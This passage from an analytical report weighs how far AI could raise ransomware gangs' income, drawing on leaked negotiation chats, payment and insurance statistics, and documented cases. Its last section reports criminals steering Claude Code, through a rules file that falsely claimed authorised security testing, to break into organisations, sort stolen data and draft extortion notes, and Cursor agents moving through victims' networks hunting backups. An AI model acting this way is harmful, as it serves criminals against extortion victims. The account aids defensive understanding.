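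Other information in the stolen files was easier to use. Gangs that found a cyber insurance policy told the victim they would not accept less than the insured amount. A gang can find such a policy with a simple search, so it doesn't need a model to do this.

Hack and Wu also found a rare example of menu pricing. A Chinese gang charged $3,000 per computer to decrypt up to nine computers and $1,500 each for 10 to 49, with further discounts for larger orders. If the lower price applied to the whole order, the pricing was flawed, because ten computers cost $15,000 while nine cost $27,000.

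### Conti's rule of thumb

In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked more than 168,000 of Conti's internal messages. They show a large organisation with specialists for each task. The specialists included negotiators, people who closed deals and trainers who taught negotiation, according to Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us*.

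Conti's pricing was less sophisticated than its staffing. *Conti and Hive ransomware operations leveraging victim chats for insights* (2022) examined the two gangs' conversations with victims. Both gangs researched a victim before naming a price, and both typically asked for about 1% of its annual revenue. The gangs seemed to choose victims mostly because their systems were easy to break into. *Ransomware Negotiation* cites an analysis that found Conti used public information to judge victims' finances and adjusted its demands to match. Meurs and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Conti prioritized stealing documents about revenue and cyber insurance.

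A flat 1% is a poor estimate of what large companies will pay. In Hack and Wu's data, 1% is close to the median share paid by small companies, but more than four times the median share paid by larger ones. A gang that uses this rule will ask large companies for too much and then have to lower its demand. Conti and Hive lowered theirs quickly, often several times in one negotiation. Binary Defense, a security firm, describes more than 40 of these negotiations over four months, including one in which Conti cut its demand from $50 million to $1 million.

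Gangs still use a looser form of the rule. Intel 471's *Ransomware negotiations what CISOs should know before negotiating* puts common demands at 1% to 5% of revenue, though some smaller organisations face a higher percentage because gangs expect them to be more desperate. Gangs can set a price this way using only public business databases.

### Black Basta, LockBit and the cost of refusing to bargain

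Messages from another gang, Black Basta, leaked on 11 February 2025, according to Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*. They run from September 2023 to September 2024. *Unpacking BlackBasta Chat Leaks*, by an amateur analyst called bencrypted, lists targets ranging from a French jewellery firm valued at $130.9 million to an American cybersecurity company valued at $3 billion. These appear to be revenue figures, which would mean that this gang also sorted victims by size, but they don't show how it used size to set a price.

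Chats with victims leaked from LockBit's affiliate panel in May 2025. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that LockBit refused to negotiate in only two of 12 chats, and that some affiliates offered discounts that would expire the same day. A negotiator at NSB Cyber, an incident response firm, told the magazine that the firm's clients got discounts averaging 48.75% of the first demand.

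Meurs and colleagues collected 237 negotiations by 23 ransomware groups from a public archive in July 2025. The table compares their figures for the four groups with the most negotiations and for Black Basta. The last column is the share of victims who paid multiplied by the average payment.

| Gang | Negotiations | Median first demand | Average discount | Share that paid | Average payment | Income per negotiation |
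|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akira | 61 | $390,000 | 22% | 33% | $256,000 | $84,000 |
| LockBit 3.0 | 45 | $1,400,000 | 8% | 7% | $40,000 | $3,000 |
| Conti | 32 | $1,040,000 | 41% | 31% | $224,000 | $70,000 |
| REvil | 20 | $2,750,000 | 35% | 35% | $348,000 | $122,000 |
| Black Basta | 5 | $600,000 | 31% | 80% | $275,000 | $220,000 |

LockBit made opening demands similar to Conti's but earned only about 4% as much per negotiation. Meurs and colleagues think LockBit's inflexibility was probably a mistake. If they are right, a gang like LockBit could earn a lot more by bargaining better, but a competent human could do that bargaining as well as an AI model could. LockBit's victims may also have had less reason to pay, and the three who did pay seem to have been small. The five Black Basta negotiations are too few to prove that the gang bargained well.

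Meurs and colleagues also analysed 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, using records from the Dutch police and an incident response firm. Victims who faced a high first demand and then received a discount paid more often than victims who faced a low fixed price. Gangs wouldn't necessarily earn more by raising their demands, because they tend to bargain with richer victims, and a victim that stays long enough to be offered a discount is already more likely to pay. In the 237 public negotiations, victims who faced larger first demands were less likely to pay once the researchers accounted for the number of messages exchanged.

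The number of messages was a better predictor of payment than the size of the discount. None of the 43 victims who exchanged ten messages or fewer paid, compared with 45% of the 85 who exchanged more than 50. But victims who intend to pay have more to discuss, so this doesn't show that a model could get more victims to pay by keeping them talking. In the police and response cases, negotiations that took more days were less likely to end in payment.

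The victim's ability to recover did matter in those cases. Victims with fully working backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay, and after the attack, a negotiator can't change whether a victim has them. Insurance didn't make payment more likely, but insured victims received smaller discounts. This fits Hack and Wu's examples of gangs treating the policy as a minimum price, though insured companies may also differ from uninsured ones in ways that affect the discount.

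Gangs were no more likely to open negotiations with high-revenue victims than with others. Meurs and colleagues suggest that attackers may not know a victim's revenue until the talks begin. Better profiling could therefore help some gangs, though much of it would just mean looking up a company's name.

Some errors were unrelated to pricing skill. In one negotiation that Meurs and colleagues quote, Akira's representative first told the victim that the gang was preparing a list of the data it had stolen. After the victim replied, the representative admitted that the gang had stolen no data, but still asked for $1 million. The first message was probably a standard text that nobody had adapted. By admitting the truth, the representative gave up a bluff that could have raised the price.

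Gangs also undercut themselves. Gurucul, a security company, reproduces a complaint by a Qilin affiliate who uses the same alias as the administrator of The Gentlemen. The affiliate had asked a victim for $500,000 and agreed with Qilin's support staff to accept $200,000. According to the complaint, the victim then said that someone from the gang's side had contacted it directly and offered to settle for $60,000. If that is true, the criminals were cheating each other, and a better estimate of what the victim would pay would not have helped the affiliate.

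### The Silent Ransom Group's $207 million

In early October 2026, an unidentified person published the internal messages of the Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, on a hidden website. *Luna Moth Files*, by an anonymous forum user called nuke, counts 5,692 messages, mostly in Russian, from August 2025 to September 2026. The gang marked 27 organisations as "gold", meaning they had paid, and recorded about $207 million from them between 3 April and 24 September 2026. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) describes all 27 as law firms. Martin, who reviewed the messages, found about 50 organisations in the records, mostly law firms.

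If the total is accurate, the average payment was $7.7 million, more than seven times the average in Coveware's cases for the third quarter of 2026. One gang would have collected, in less than six months, a quarter of what Chainalysis estimates all ransomware victims paid in 2025.

Chainalysis linked cryptocurrency addresses in the archive to known extortions by the gang, so at least part of the archive is probably genuine. But the company said it could not "speak to the totality of claims", and it did not confirm the $207 million. Martin describes the archive as a mixture of apparent records of real extortion, abandoned plans, boasting and violent fantasies.

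Outside reports suggest a smaller sum, though they are incomplete. *Advokatbyråer tvingas betala hundratals miljoner till hackare* (Stenlund, 2026) put the total that hackers had taken from large international law firms at about $50 million by 11 August. If the gang had earned its claimed income at a steady rate, it would have had about $155 million by then. Unreported payments, a surge in August and September, or exaggeration could explain the gap.

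The American law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges may have paid a gang between $18 million and $20 million within three days of the demand. *$20 миллионов за три дня* (Antipov, 2026) cites a report of the payment by the trade publication The Insurer. Weil confirmed the incident but not the payment. If the report is right, the gang may have asked for too little. In Ryan and colleagues' bargaining model, a victim pays at once only when the demand is no higher than what it would have offered anyway.

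The evidence is better for a smaller payment to another gang. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) describes a leaked chat and a trail of bitcoin transactions showing that an American public body paid a gang called Kairos $1 million to keep stolen files private, even though the gang had not encrypted anything. Law firms are therefore not the only victims willing to pay large sums for a promise not to publish their files.

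### How the gang reached such prices

The Silent Ransom Group relied on callers who posed as IT support and persuaded employees to give them remote access. *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) reports that, according to Check Point's analysis of the leaked files, one criminal kept the victim talking while another controlled the computer. When calls failed, the gang sometimes sent somebody to the victim's office to copy files in person, a tactic the FBI had warned about in May. Martin reports that the gang recruited these visitors through disguised job advertisements, and that its apparent leader thought only one recruit in ten was usable.

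After breaking into one computer, the gang rarely needed to gain control of the rest of the network. Steen (2026) explains in *Ransomware in focus* that a law firm partner's computer may hold or give access to enough confidential material to put the whole firm under pressure.

The gang set its first demands in an ordinary way. Steen, whose firm S-RM has handled several of these cases, reports demands in the seven to eight figures. Although the gang had victims' confidential documents, it justified these demands with profit and revenue figures from public sources such as ZoomInfo, a commercial business database. S-RM's clients sometimes settled for much less, so the first demand was not always close to what a victim would pay.

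The Silent Ransom Group bargained more harshly than the gangs in most earlier leaks. It often set a new deadline every day, telephoned employees and revealed a victim's name on its website one letter at a time. In the negotiation that ended at $6 million, a gang member mocked the first offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero". Later entries record $500,000, $1.5 million, $2.25 million, $3 million and $3.5 million. If these were the victim's offers, the final increases were getting smaller, which normally suggests that a buyer is near its limit. A gang that drew that conclusion would have settled for about $3.5 million, but the Silent Ransom Group held out and collected another $2.5 million, or 71% more. In Hack and Wu's $12 million case, the victim's offers also rose by shrinking amounts, from $1 million to $1.4 million, and that gang settled for $1.5 million.

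This kind of persistence could be worth as much as any information in the files. But a victim that really has reached its limit may walk away, and the published accounts describe too few failed negotiations to show how often that happened to the Silent Ransom Group.

Targeting law firms doesn't by itself explain the Silent Ransom Group's income. Steen counts 22 law firms among the group's 27 publicly known victims in the first half of 2026 (these are not the 27 that the gang marked as paid). In the same period, INC Ransom had 39 law firms among its victims, Qilin had 34 and Akira had 18. GuidePoint could trace only $8.7 million in payments to Akira for those six months. Even if all of it had come from the 18 law firms, they would have paid less than $500,000 each on average. The Silent Ransom Group probably earned more because it chose richer firms, took more sensitive files and bargained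 harder, but we can't tell from the records how much each of these contributed.

Experience may have helped the group, which SOCRadar, a security company, describes as an offshoot of Conti, a gang that had trained its own negotiators. Nothing published from the leaked chats shows the group using AI to choose victims, read stolen files, set demands or negotiate. Martin, Check Point and Coveware describe deception and pressure by people. The thousands of messages may yet turn out to mention AI, but so far the case is evidence of what criminals can earn without it.

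This gives the pricing view some support, because it suggests that some organisations will pay far more than gangs usually collect. A model that gave ordinary gangs the same judgement and persistence could therefore raise their income sharply. But this gang's growth seems to have depended on finding people to make the calls and visits. It recorded only about 50 organisations in a year, and a small team can bargain with that many. More help with negotiation would have benefited this gang less than more access to the right computers.

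High prices also provoke a response. Antipov (2026), in *Ни денег, ни гарантий*, reports that the law firms' payments were so large that insurers urgently had to change their terms. Coveware expects most of the 100 highest-earning American law firms to have been attacked by the end of the campaign. Firms that see so many competitors attacked first have time to prepare, and some may decide in advance not to pay.

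### Victims missing from the leaks

In Meurs and colleagues' collection of negotiations, ten Conti victims paid a total of about $2.2 million. The same paper cites research that traced $80 million in payments to the gang, so the public negotiations cover less than 3% of its known income. Crystal Blockchain's *The Conti Leaks Part Two* (2022) reports that most of Conti's attacks never became public and that the victims did not report them to the police. The missing negotiations include many that went well for the gang, perhaps at much higher prices.

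Leaked chats also leave out victims who never replied. This makes gangs look more successful than they are, because a victim that opens a negotiation is more likely to pay. Ransomware.live, the public archive that Meurs and colleagues used, has a bias in the other direction because it collects chats that gangs published on their leak sites, often to punish victims who refused to pay. The Silent Ransom Group, for example, showed new victims the transcripts of organisations that had not paid. The archive lists 146 of the group's victims but holds only two of its negotiations.

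These biases may partly cancel out. Victims paid in 22% of the 237 public negotiations, close to the 25% who paid in the 481 police and response cases, which include victims who never contacted the attackers. Even if the payment rates are about right, the settlement amounts may be unrepresentative, because a gang has no reason to publish its negotiation with a large company that paid quickly and quietly.

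The most important number is the maximum a victim would have paid, and these records almost never include it. The chats contain what victims told the gang, and victims have good reason to understate their limit. One law firm told the Silent Ransom Group that its executives had authorised $1 million, but it may have been willing to pay more. A $500,000 settlement after a $13 million demand could mean that the gang accepted far less than the victim would have paid, or that it took everything the victim could raise.

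An insider might tell a gang the most a victim will pay. TechSpot's *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers* describes a negotiator at DigitalMint, a firm that represents victims, who secretly worked with hackers while handling live cases. A negotiator can know how much a client has authorised. The gang usually can't find that figure by having a model read the stolen files, because executives, lawyers and insurers settle on it after the theft, in conversations the gang hasn't copied.

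## What payment and insurance figures show

Payment and insurance figures offer a rough test of the three views because they cover far more victims than the leaked chats and run to the autumn of 2026. The chats cover a few hundred negotiations, many of them several years old.

If AI mainly helps extortionists break in, the number of victims should rise quickly while the average victim pays the same or less, because the additional victims are smaller or have less to lose. If AI mainly helps them read stolen files and set prices, a larger share of victims should pay, or settlements should move closer to what victims can afford, even if the number of victims stays the same. If revenue is limited by victims' reasons to pay, gangs may attack more organisations and make better demands, but their total revenue should hardly grow.

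Both the intrusion view and the view that victims' reasons set the limit are consistent with more victims and less money per victim, so total revenue is the best way to tell them apart. But total revenue would also stay flat if AI had done nothing for extortionists.

### More victims, about the same money

The number of victims has clearly grown. GuidePoint counted 2,760 on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, 75% more than a year earlier, according to Hinton. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) records 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, up 45%. GuidePoint's count for those six months was lower, at about 4,400, but GuidePoint Security reported similar growth of 43% for the second quarter.

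Both firms count the victims that gangs name in their posts. GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025) warns that the alleged victims have not confirmed its data. Arete, an incident response firm, told Chainalysis that in 2025 several groups reposted old victims or copied victims from other groups' sites.

Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, estimates that victims paid $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, although gangs claimed 50% more victims. The 8% fall will probably disappear as Chainalysis finds more payments made in 2025. It has already raised its estimate for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million, and a proportional increase would bring the 2025 figure to about $900 million, 1% above 2024. Even then, revenue per claimed victim would have fallen by a third.

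In 2025, the number of victims rose sharply and total revenue stayed flat, as we would expect if victims' reasons to pay limited revenue. But annual totals have varied widely before. Earlier Chainalysis estimates were $766 million for 2021, $457 million for 2022 and $1.1 billion for 2023. AI would have to change revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars for its effect to be noticeable among changes of that size.

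A few large payments can also change the total substantially. Antipov cites reports that three American law firms paid a combined $46 million or more from May 2026, which is nearly 6% of the payments Chainalysis has traced from all victims in 2025. If the Silent Ransom Group's own records are accurate, the payments it received could be enough on their own to make total payments grow strongly in 2026.

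In the Chainalysis data, ransom payments worldwide run above their normal level for the 30 days after access brokers receive unusually large payments. Leak-site posts about American victims also run above normal, starting after about ten days. This supports the intrusion view, since it suggests that more access leads to more revenue. However, ransom payments begin to rise almost immediately, sooner than most gangs could break in, negotiate and collect. Part of the link may therefore come from gangs buying access when ransoms come in.

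### Payment rates depend on who is in the sample

Estimates of the share of victims who pay range from about a fifth to more than half. In Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, 69% of victims refused to pay, so 31% paid, according to Security Point Break's *Verizon 2026 DBIR biggest security shifts* (2026). Surveys produce much higher rates. The security company Proofpoint found that 54% of extorted organisations worldwide pay, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Among organisations whose data attackers had encrypted, 48% paid, according to Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026).

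In Dutch records, the share of victims who paid depends heavily on the sample. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, analysed the police and incident response records that *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* later reused. Among victims who appeared only in the police reports, 21% paid, compared with 52% of those who appeared only in an incident response firm's files. Victims probably call such a firm when they are in serious trouble, and some call because they are already thinking of paying.

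| Sample | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports only (Meurs and colleagues) | 2019 to 2022 | 21% |
| Incident response files only (Meurs and colleagues) | 2020 to 2022 | 52% |
| Verizon's breach data (Security Point Break) | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | 31% |
| Payments traced by Chainalysis | 2025 | 28% |
| Survey of encrypted victims (Sophos) | 2026 report | 48% |
| Proofpoint's survey (SC Media) | 2026 report | 54% |
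| Clients of Coveware | Q3 2026 | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint's clients (Hinton) | Q3 2026 | Just under 21% |

Comparisons between rows are weak evidence of whether victims have become less willing to pay. But the clients of Coveware and GuidePoint also called for help, and only about a fifth of them paid in the latest quarter. A real decline since 2022 is therefore likely, even allowing for differences between countries.

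The Chainalysis rate has fallen much more abruptly. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts it at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Chainalysis links the latest drop to the surge in claimed victims. If its rate is a share of those victims, 50% more claims would have cut it from 63.8% to about 43% even if the same number of victims had paid. The rest of the drop, to 28.8%, would mean that about a third fewer victims paid.

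These rates don't suggest that better threats are persuading more victims to pay. In Coveware's cases, the payment rate for data-only extortion, where reading the stolen files should help most, was 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*. It fell to 15% in the second quarter of 2026 and recovered slightly in the third. Gangs' use of AI could still have slowed the decline.

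### Larger payments from fewer victims

The average payment looks more favorable to the pricing view, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. This table gives Coveware's figures for six quarters, some of them calculated from its published percentage changes.

| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $1.13 million | $400,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $377,000 | $140,000 |
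| Q4 2025 | $592,000 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $681,000 | $300,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $1.88 million | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $1.03 million | $400,000 |

The median and the average both nearly tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Measured from the second quarter of 2025 instead, the median did not change and the average fell by 9%.

In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment nearly tripled while the median halved. Coveware attributes such spikes to a few very large settlements, usually by victims who needed a decryption key. For example, if Coveware's clients had made 40 payments averaging $680,000, three more of $18 million each (about what two of the law firms reportedly paid) would have raised the average to $1.89 million.

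The median payment can rise without gangs charging anyone more, if the victims who would pay least stop paying. Suppose five victims pay $5,000, $8,000, $13,000, $60,000 and $1 million. If the two smallest payers start refusing, the median rises from $13,000 to $60,000 and the total falls by about 1%. Something like this probably happened in 2025. Chainalysis found that the median rose by 368%, from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, but if the number of payers fell by a third and the total by 8%, the average payment rose by only about 36%.

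Verizon's median, by contrast, fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Its data cover more than 22,000 breaches of all kinds between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). That period includes most of the year in which the Chainalysis median more than quadrupled.

The median first demand in Sophos' survey was $698,000, down from $1.3 million in the previous year's report. The payment rate was 48%, slightly below the four-year average of 50%. If gangs had used better information to avoid excessive demands that drive victims away, more victims should have paid. Demands may have fallen simply because gangs attacked smaller organisations. Sophos also found that attackers ask for more when they have gained access to a privileged system that is hard to fix, so the demand depends partly on how well the intrusion went.

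### What predicted the ransom in Dutch cases

Market averages can't separate the effect of a richer victim from that of a better negotiator. Regressions on individual cases can at least compare victims of similar size with similar backups. *Ransomware Economics* analysed 382 attacks with a hurdle model, which estimates the chance that a victim pays (p in the revenue formula) separately from the sum it pays if it does (a). The table shows how each characteristic affected p and a when the others stayed the same. The odds of paying are the chance that a victim pays divided by the chance that it doesn't.

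| Characteristic | Odds of paying | Ransom among payers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully recoverable backups | 96% lower | No clear effect |
| Partly recoverable backups | 58% lower | No clear effect |
| In the response firm's files only | 24 times higher | No clear effect |
| Confirmed data theft | No clear effect | 4.4 times higher |
| Insurance covering ransomware | No clear effect | 2.8 times higher |
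| Ten times the revenue | No clear effect | About 1.5 to 2.5 times higher |

Victims' decisions to pay depended mainly on whether they could recover without the criminals' help. The amount they paid depended on their size, their insurance and whether the gang had stolen data. This fits the third view's account of the payment rate, but better pricing could still raise the average settlement.

Attackers stole data in about a fifth of the cases where it is known whether they did, and these cases brought in €43 million of the €50 million that victims paid. The average ransom was €1.23 million with data theft and €89,000 without it, a ratio of about 14. Most of that gap reflects other differences between the victims. After adjusting for these, the model estimates that ransoms were 4.4 times as high with data theft. (The paper's abstract gives 5.5, but its results table implies 4.4.) The model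 doesn't measure the gangs' skill, and more skilled gangs may be both more likely to steal data and better at collecting money.

The cases date from before criminals used language models much, so the gangs earned this premium with human readers or without reading the files at all. A model that reads more of the files could increase the premium. But the estimate compares stealing data with not stealing any, so it doesn't show how much closer reading would add. Nearly all the victims also had their data encrypted, so the premium may not apply to data-only extortion.

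The effect of revenue on the ransom is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives a 0.12% higher ransom for 1% more revenue, but that number appears to come from the half of the model that predicts whether victims pay. The correct coefficient is 0.39. Depending on which logarithm the researchers used, a company with ten times the revenue paid either about 1.5 or about 2.5 times as much. Both are less than the roughly threefold difference in Hack and Wu's data. The gangs may have been undercharging large companies, or large companies may have been better at resisting.

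The paper also estimates how many victims would pay a given price, which leaked chats rarely reveal. It assumes that victims who paid would not have paid any more, and that those who refused would have accepted slightly less than the gang's last demand. The first assumption understates victims' willingness to pay and the second overstates it, but both lead to a similar estimate, that about 35% would pay €100,000.

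A gang that charged everyone €100,000 would therefore have earned about €35,000 per victim, while the gangs in the sample earned about €117,000. A higher single price might have earned more than €35,000, and a few huge payments account for much of the €117,000. Still, the gap suggests that gangs were already charging richer victims much more, which reduces what they could gain by using AI to do the same.

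### What insurance changes

In the Dutch records, 44% of insured victims paid, compared with 24% of uninsured ones. That difference disappears when the model accounts for other characteristics. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* suggests this may be because insurance often covers both the ransom and income lost during an outage, which makes both paying and refusing cheaper. Insurance also lets victims bear higher costs either way, which may explain the larger payments. Companies that depend heavily on their computers may also be more likely to buy insurance.

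Insurers' claims are a poor measure of gangs' revenue for the same reason. The average ransomware claim at Coalition, a cyber insurer, was $292,000 in 2024, according to figures that Meurs and colleagues cite. A claim can include the cost of recovery and lost income, so it can be large even when the victim pays no ransom. If AI helped gangs break into more companies that refused to pay, insurers could receive many more claims while the gangs earned nothing extra. Beazley's 38% rise in reported incidents could therefore have happened without any rise in extortionists' income.

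According to Antipov, in the law-firm cases, WilmerHale paid at least $18 million, of which its insurer CNA covered $10 million, the full limit of the firm's primary policy. The policy limit therefore did not cap the ransom. Goodwin Procter paid about $10 million. Insurers reportedly raised renewal prices for law firms by 10% to 20% in response, and at least one stopped accepting new clients in the profession.

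### Splitting the change in GuidePoint's figures

GuidePoint publishes a figure for each of the three factors in the revenue formula, so the logarithmic split can be applied to them. The share of its clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. The expected payment per case therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Multiplied by | Natural logarithm |
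|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims posted on leak sites | About 1,580 | 2,760 | 1.75 | +0.56 |
| Share of clients who paid | 50% | 20.7% | 0.41 | −0.88 |
| Average payment | $240,000 | $321,000 | 1.34 | +0.29 |
| Product | $189 million | $183 million | 0.97 | −0.03 |

On these figures, gangs gained about twice as much from breaking into more victims' systems as from using pricing to get larger payments. But a larger share of victims refused to pay, which cancelled both gains.

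The calculation is only an illustration, because it multiplies numbers that describe different groups. The victim count includes everyone the gangs posted, while the payment figures come from GuidePoint's clients, whose cases tend to be severe and who often carry insurance. The samples are also small, with 18 negotiations in the first and 29 in the second. If the true payment rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. With six payers out of 29, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 40%. Across that range, the product could have fallen by as much as about 60% or risen by almost 90%.

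Because leak sites omit many victims who paid, the number of victims listed also rises when fewer victims pay, even if attacks don't increase. Suppose gangs removed every payer and GuidePoint's payment rates applied to all victims. The true number of victims would then have been about 3,150 in the third quarter of 2025 and 3,480 a year later, an increase of 10% instead of 75%. Revenue would have fallen by 39%. This is an extreme case, since some payers appear on leak sites and the payment rate among all victims probably fell by less. With Coveware's rates, which fell only from 23% to about 20%, the increase would still be 68%.

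Coveware's figures for the same two quarters give the opposite result. Its expected payment per case rose from about $87,000 to $205,000. Multiplying these amounts by GuidePoint's victim counts implies that gangs' revenue more than quadrupled, and that larger payments contributed more to the increase than additional victims did. The rise in payments is this large partly because Coveware's average was unusually low in the third quarter of 2025. Figures from two experienced firms can therefore support opposite conclusions about pricing and break-ins simply because the firms have different clients.

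### Other causes of the same changes

Even complete payment records would not isolate the effect of AI, because other changes affect the same three numbers. One such change is in the mix of victims, and observers disagree about its direction. Corsin Camichel of eCrime.ch, which tracks leak sites, told Chainalysis that gangs were attacking more small and medium-sized companies. The Record attributes the higher median payment to gangs focusing on larger victims. Attacking more small companies would lower the average payment and attacking more large ones would raise it, whether or not the gangs used AI to set prices.

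Turnover among the gangs could also lower the payment rate, because victims have less reason to trust a new group with no record of keeping its promises. Check Point Research found that 14 groups active at the end of 2025 had disappeared in the first quarter of 2026 and that 21 new names had appeared. Police action drives some of this turnover. University of Twente's *Ransomware*, a summary of Tom Meurs's doctoral research, reports that nearly half of ransomware groups stop operating after interventions such as arrests, sanctions or the seizure of leak sites.

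Stricter disclosure rules, better backups and changes in insurance terms can also make victims less willing to pay. If this happens while AI makes gangs better at bargaining, the payment rate may not change even though AI is helping the gangs.

Falling payments may also lead gangs to adopt AI. Arete told Chainalysis that some groups had responded to falling payments by studying stolen data so they could make more specific threats. In its report on the first half of 2026, Arete (2026) adds that groups appeared to be using AI for this more often. If so, a simple comparison of AI use and payments would make AI look useless or even harmful to gangs, because they would have adopted it when few victims were paying. Proofpoint, by contrast, sees criminals using AI mostly for phishing and for researching targets, which would add victims. Neither firm estimates the extra revenue from these uses.

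The growth in victims has a similar problem, because it began before the most capable models arrived. Claimed victims rose 50% in 2025. Exploited software flaws became the most common way into the organisations in Verizon's data, which covered a period ending about five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. If posted victims had kept growing at the 43% a year that GuidePoint measured in the second quarter of 2026, the third quarter would have had about 2,250, but it had about 500 more. AI agents may explain some of that excess, but so may a few active new groups. Earlier AI tools may also have contributed to the growth before that quarter.

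A modest effect on bargaining would be even harder to see. If AI had made GuidePoint's clients 10% more likely to pay in the third quarter of 2026, the payment rate without it would have been about 19% instead of 21%, a difference of roughly half a client.

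## What criminals have used AI for in documented cases

Payment totals can't isolate the effect of AI, but individual cases can show what criminals used it for. Some of the evidence comes from the criminals' own records, such as prompts they typed into an AI company's model, leaked gang chats, and data on servers that hackers left open to the internet. In other cases, investigators have only the traces an attacker left on a victim's network, or only a gang's claims about itself. LeMagIT's *Ransomware & IA* (September 2026) concluded that extortionists now use AI both to value stolen data and to carry out attacks. The evidence for its use in attacks is much stronger, though partly because it is easier to collect.

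### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of a single campaign, by the extortionist mentioned earlier who used Claude Code. This criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

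The criminal used AI at every stage. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal get into networks, collected passwords and disguised malicious programs so that security software would miss them. It then copied data and sorted it by how the criminal could make money from it. The criminal had written a file of standing instructions, which included a false claim to be an authorised security tester, but left many decisions to the model, including which data to take and how to word the threats.

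The criminal didn't encrypt anything, so the scheme depended on the threat to publish the stolen data. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to suggest a suitable ransom, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's finances, number of employees and industry regulations. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic writes in the same report that some exceeded $500,000. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay before penalties began to mount.

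The model also produced "profit plans". Anthropic reconstructs one for an organisation that relied on donors. The plan lists the organisation's budget, cash, salaries and donor records, then compares four options: demanding money from the organisation, selling the data, threatening individual donors, and trying the organisation first with the others as a fallback. It includes an estimate of the chance that a direct demand would succeed, though nobody knows whether such estimates were any good. Threatening donors separately would partly get around the problem that a company may not care about one person's secret, but it would require many small negotiations, which only a criminal with cheap labour could handle.

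Anthropic, which banned the accounts, reports no payments, so the case shows that the criminal used AI, but any revenue figure is a guess. If 15% of the 17 victims had paid, the rate Coveware saw for data-only extortion in the second quarter of 2026, the criminal would have received two or three payments. At the full amounts demanded, those would total between $200,000 and $1.3 million, though victims who pay usually get a discount.

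How much of that counts as uplift depends on what the criminal could have done without AI. The largest demands were nearly seven times the smallest. Claude could have produced that spread by fitting each demand to its victim, but so could a criminal who spent a few minutes working out 1% of each victim's revenue. Breaking into 17 organisations in a month would normally take a team, so the break-ins are probably the part this criminal could least have managed alone. Reading 17 stolen archives would also have taken one person a long time.

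The same report describes two shorter cases. In one, a criminal sold ransomware that AI had written. In the other, a criminal used Claude to build profiles of people from data collected by password-stealing malware. Anthropic classes the profiling as fraud, so the case doesn't show what profiling adds to a ransom.

### Agents inside victims' networks

Sophos (July 2026) judged that AI had so far mainly sped up cybercrime. Attackers developed and tested their tools much faster, but they still had to get into a network, move through it and copy data out, mostly with familiar techniques. Several ransomware cases from 2026 fit that description.

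The best-documented case is that of Aur0ra, a group that has run a leak site since about April 2026. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports what Sophos learned from files left by the group's AI coding assistant, Cursor. The attackers gave AI agents stolen logins, a target and a goal. The agents then mapped the network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further direction. In some networks they gained administrator control. People still did the initial break-in and launched the ransomware.

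The agents were useful but unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* summarises research by the security firm Gambit, which found that the group used Cursor against ten victims between 8 April and 26 May, though the agent sometimes failed. According to OODA Loop, Reuters confirmed that at least seven companies were breached. OODA Loop likens the operator to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call". If that comparison is right, the model supplied expertise the operator lacked.

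In one instruction, the group told an agent to find the victim's backup servers. This is a hacking task, but it affects payment because victims with working backups are much less likely to pay. An agent that finds the backups could therefore raise the payment rate more than one that writes better threats.

There is no sign yet that it did so here. Three of the victims whose networks the agents had gained administrator control over later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site, so they probably hadn't paid. Markovic doesn't report who set the demands.

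The evidence of AI use is more indirect in a case involving 3AM, another ransomware group. In September 2026 one of its affiliates broke into a group of schools in Britain and connected their separate networks so that an account in one could reach the others. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, explains that the security company Bitdefender suspected an AI model was involved because of the timing of the commands. When a command failed, the attacker tried again after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the new version differed by a word or was a complete rewrite. A person would need longer to rewrite a command than to change one word. Moving on to a new task took minutes, as if a human were reading the results and deciding what to do next.

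Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's own machine, so it can't tell which model the affiliate used, whether the affiliate was copying commands from a chatbot by hand, or who chose the ransom. A model's habits may be visible in a series of commands, but the ransom amount doesn't show whether a person or a model chose it.

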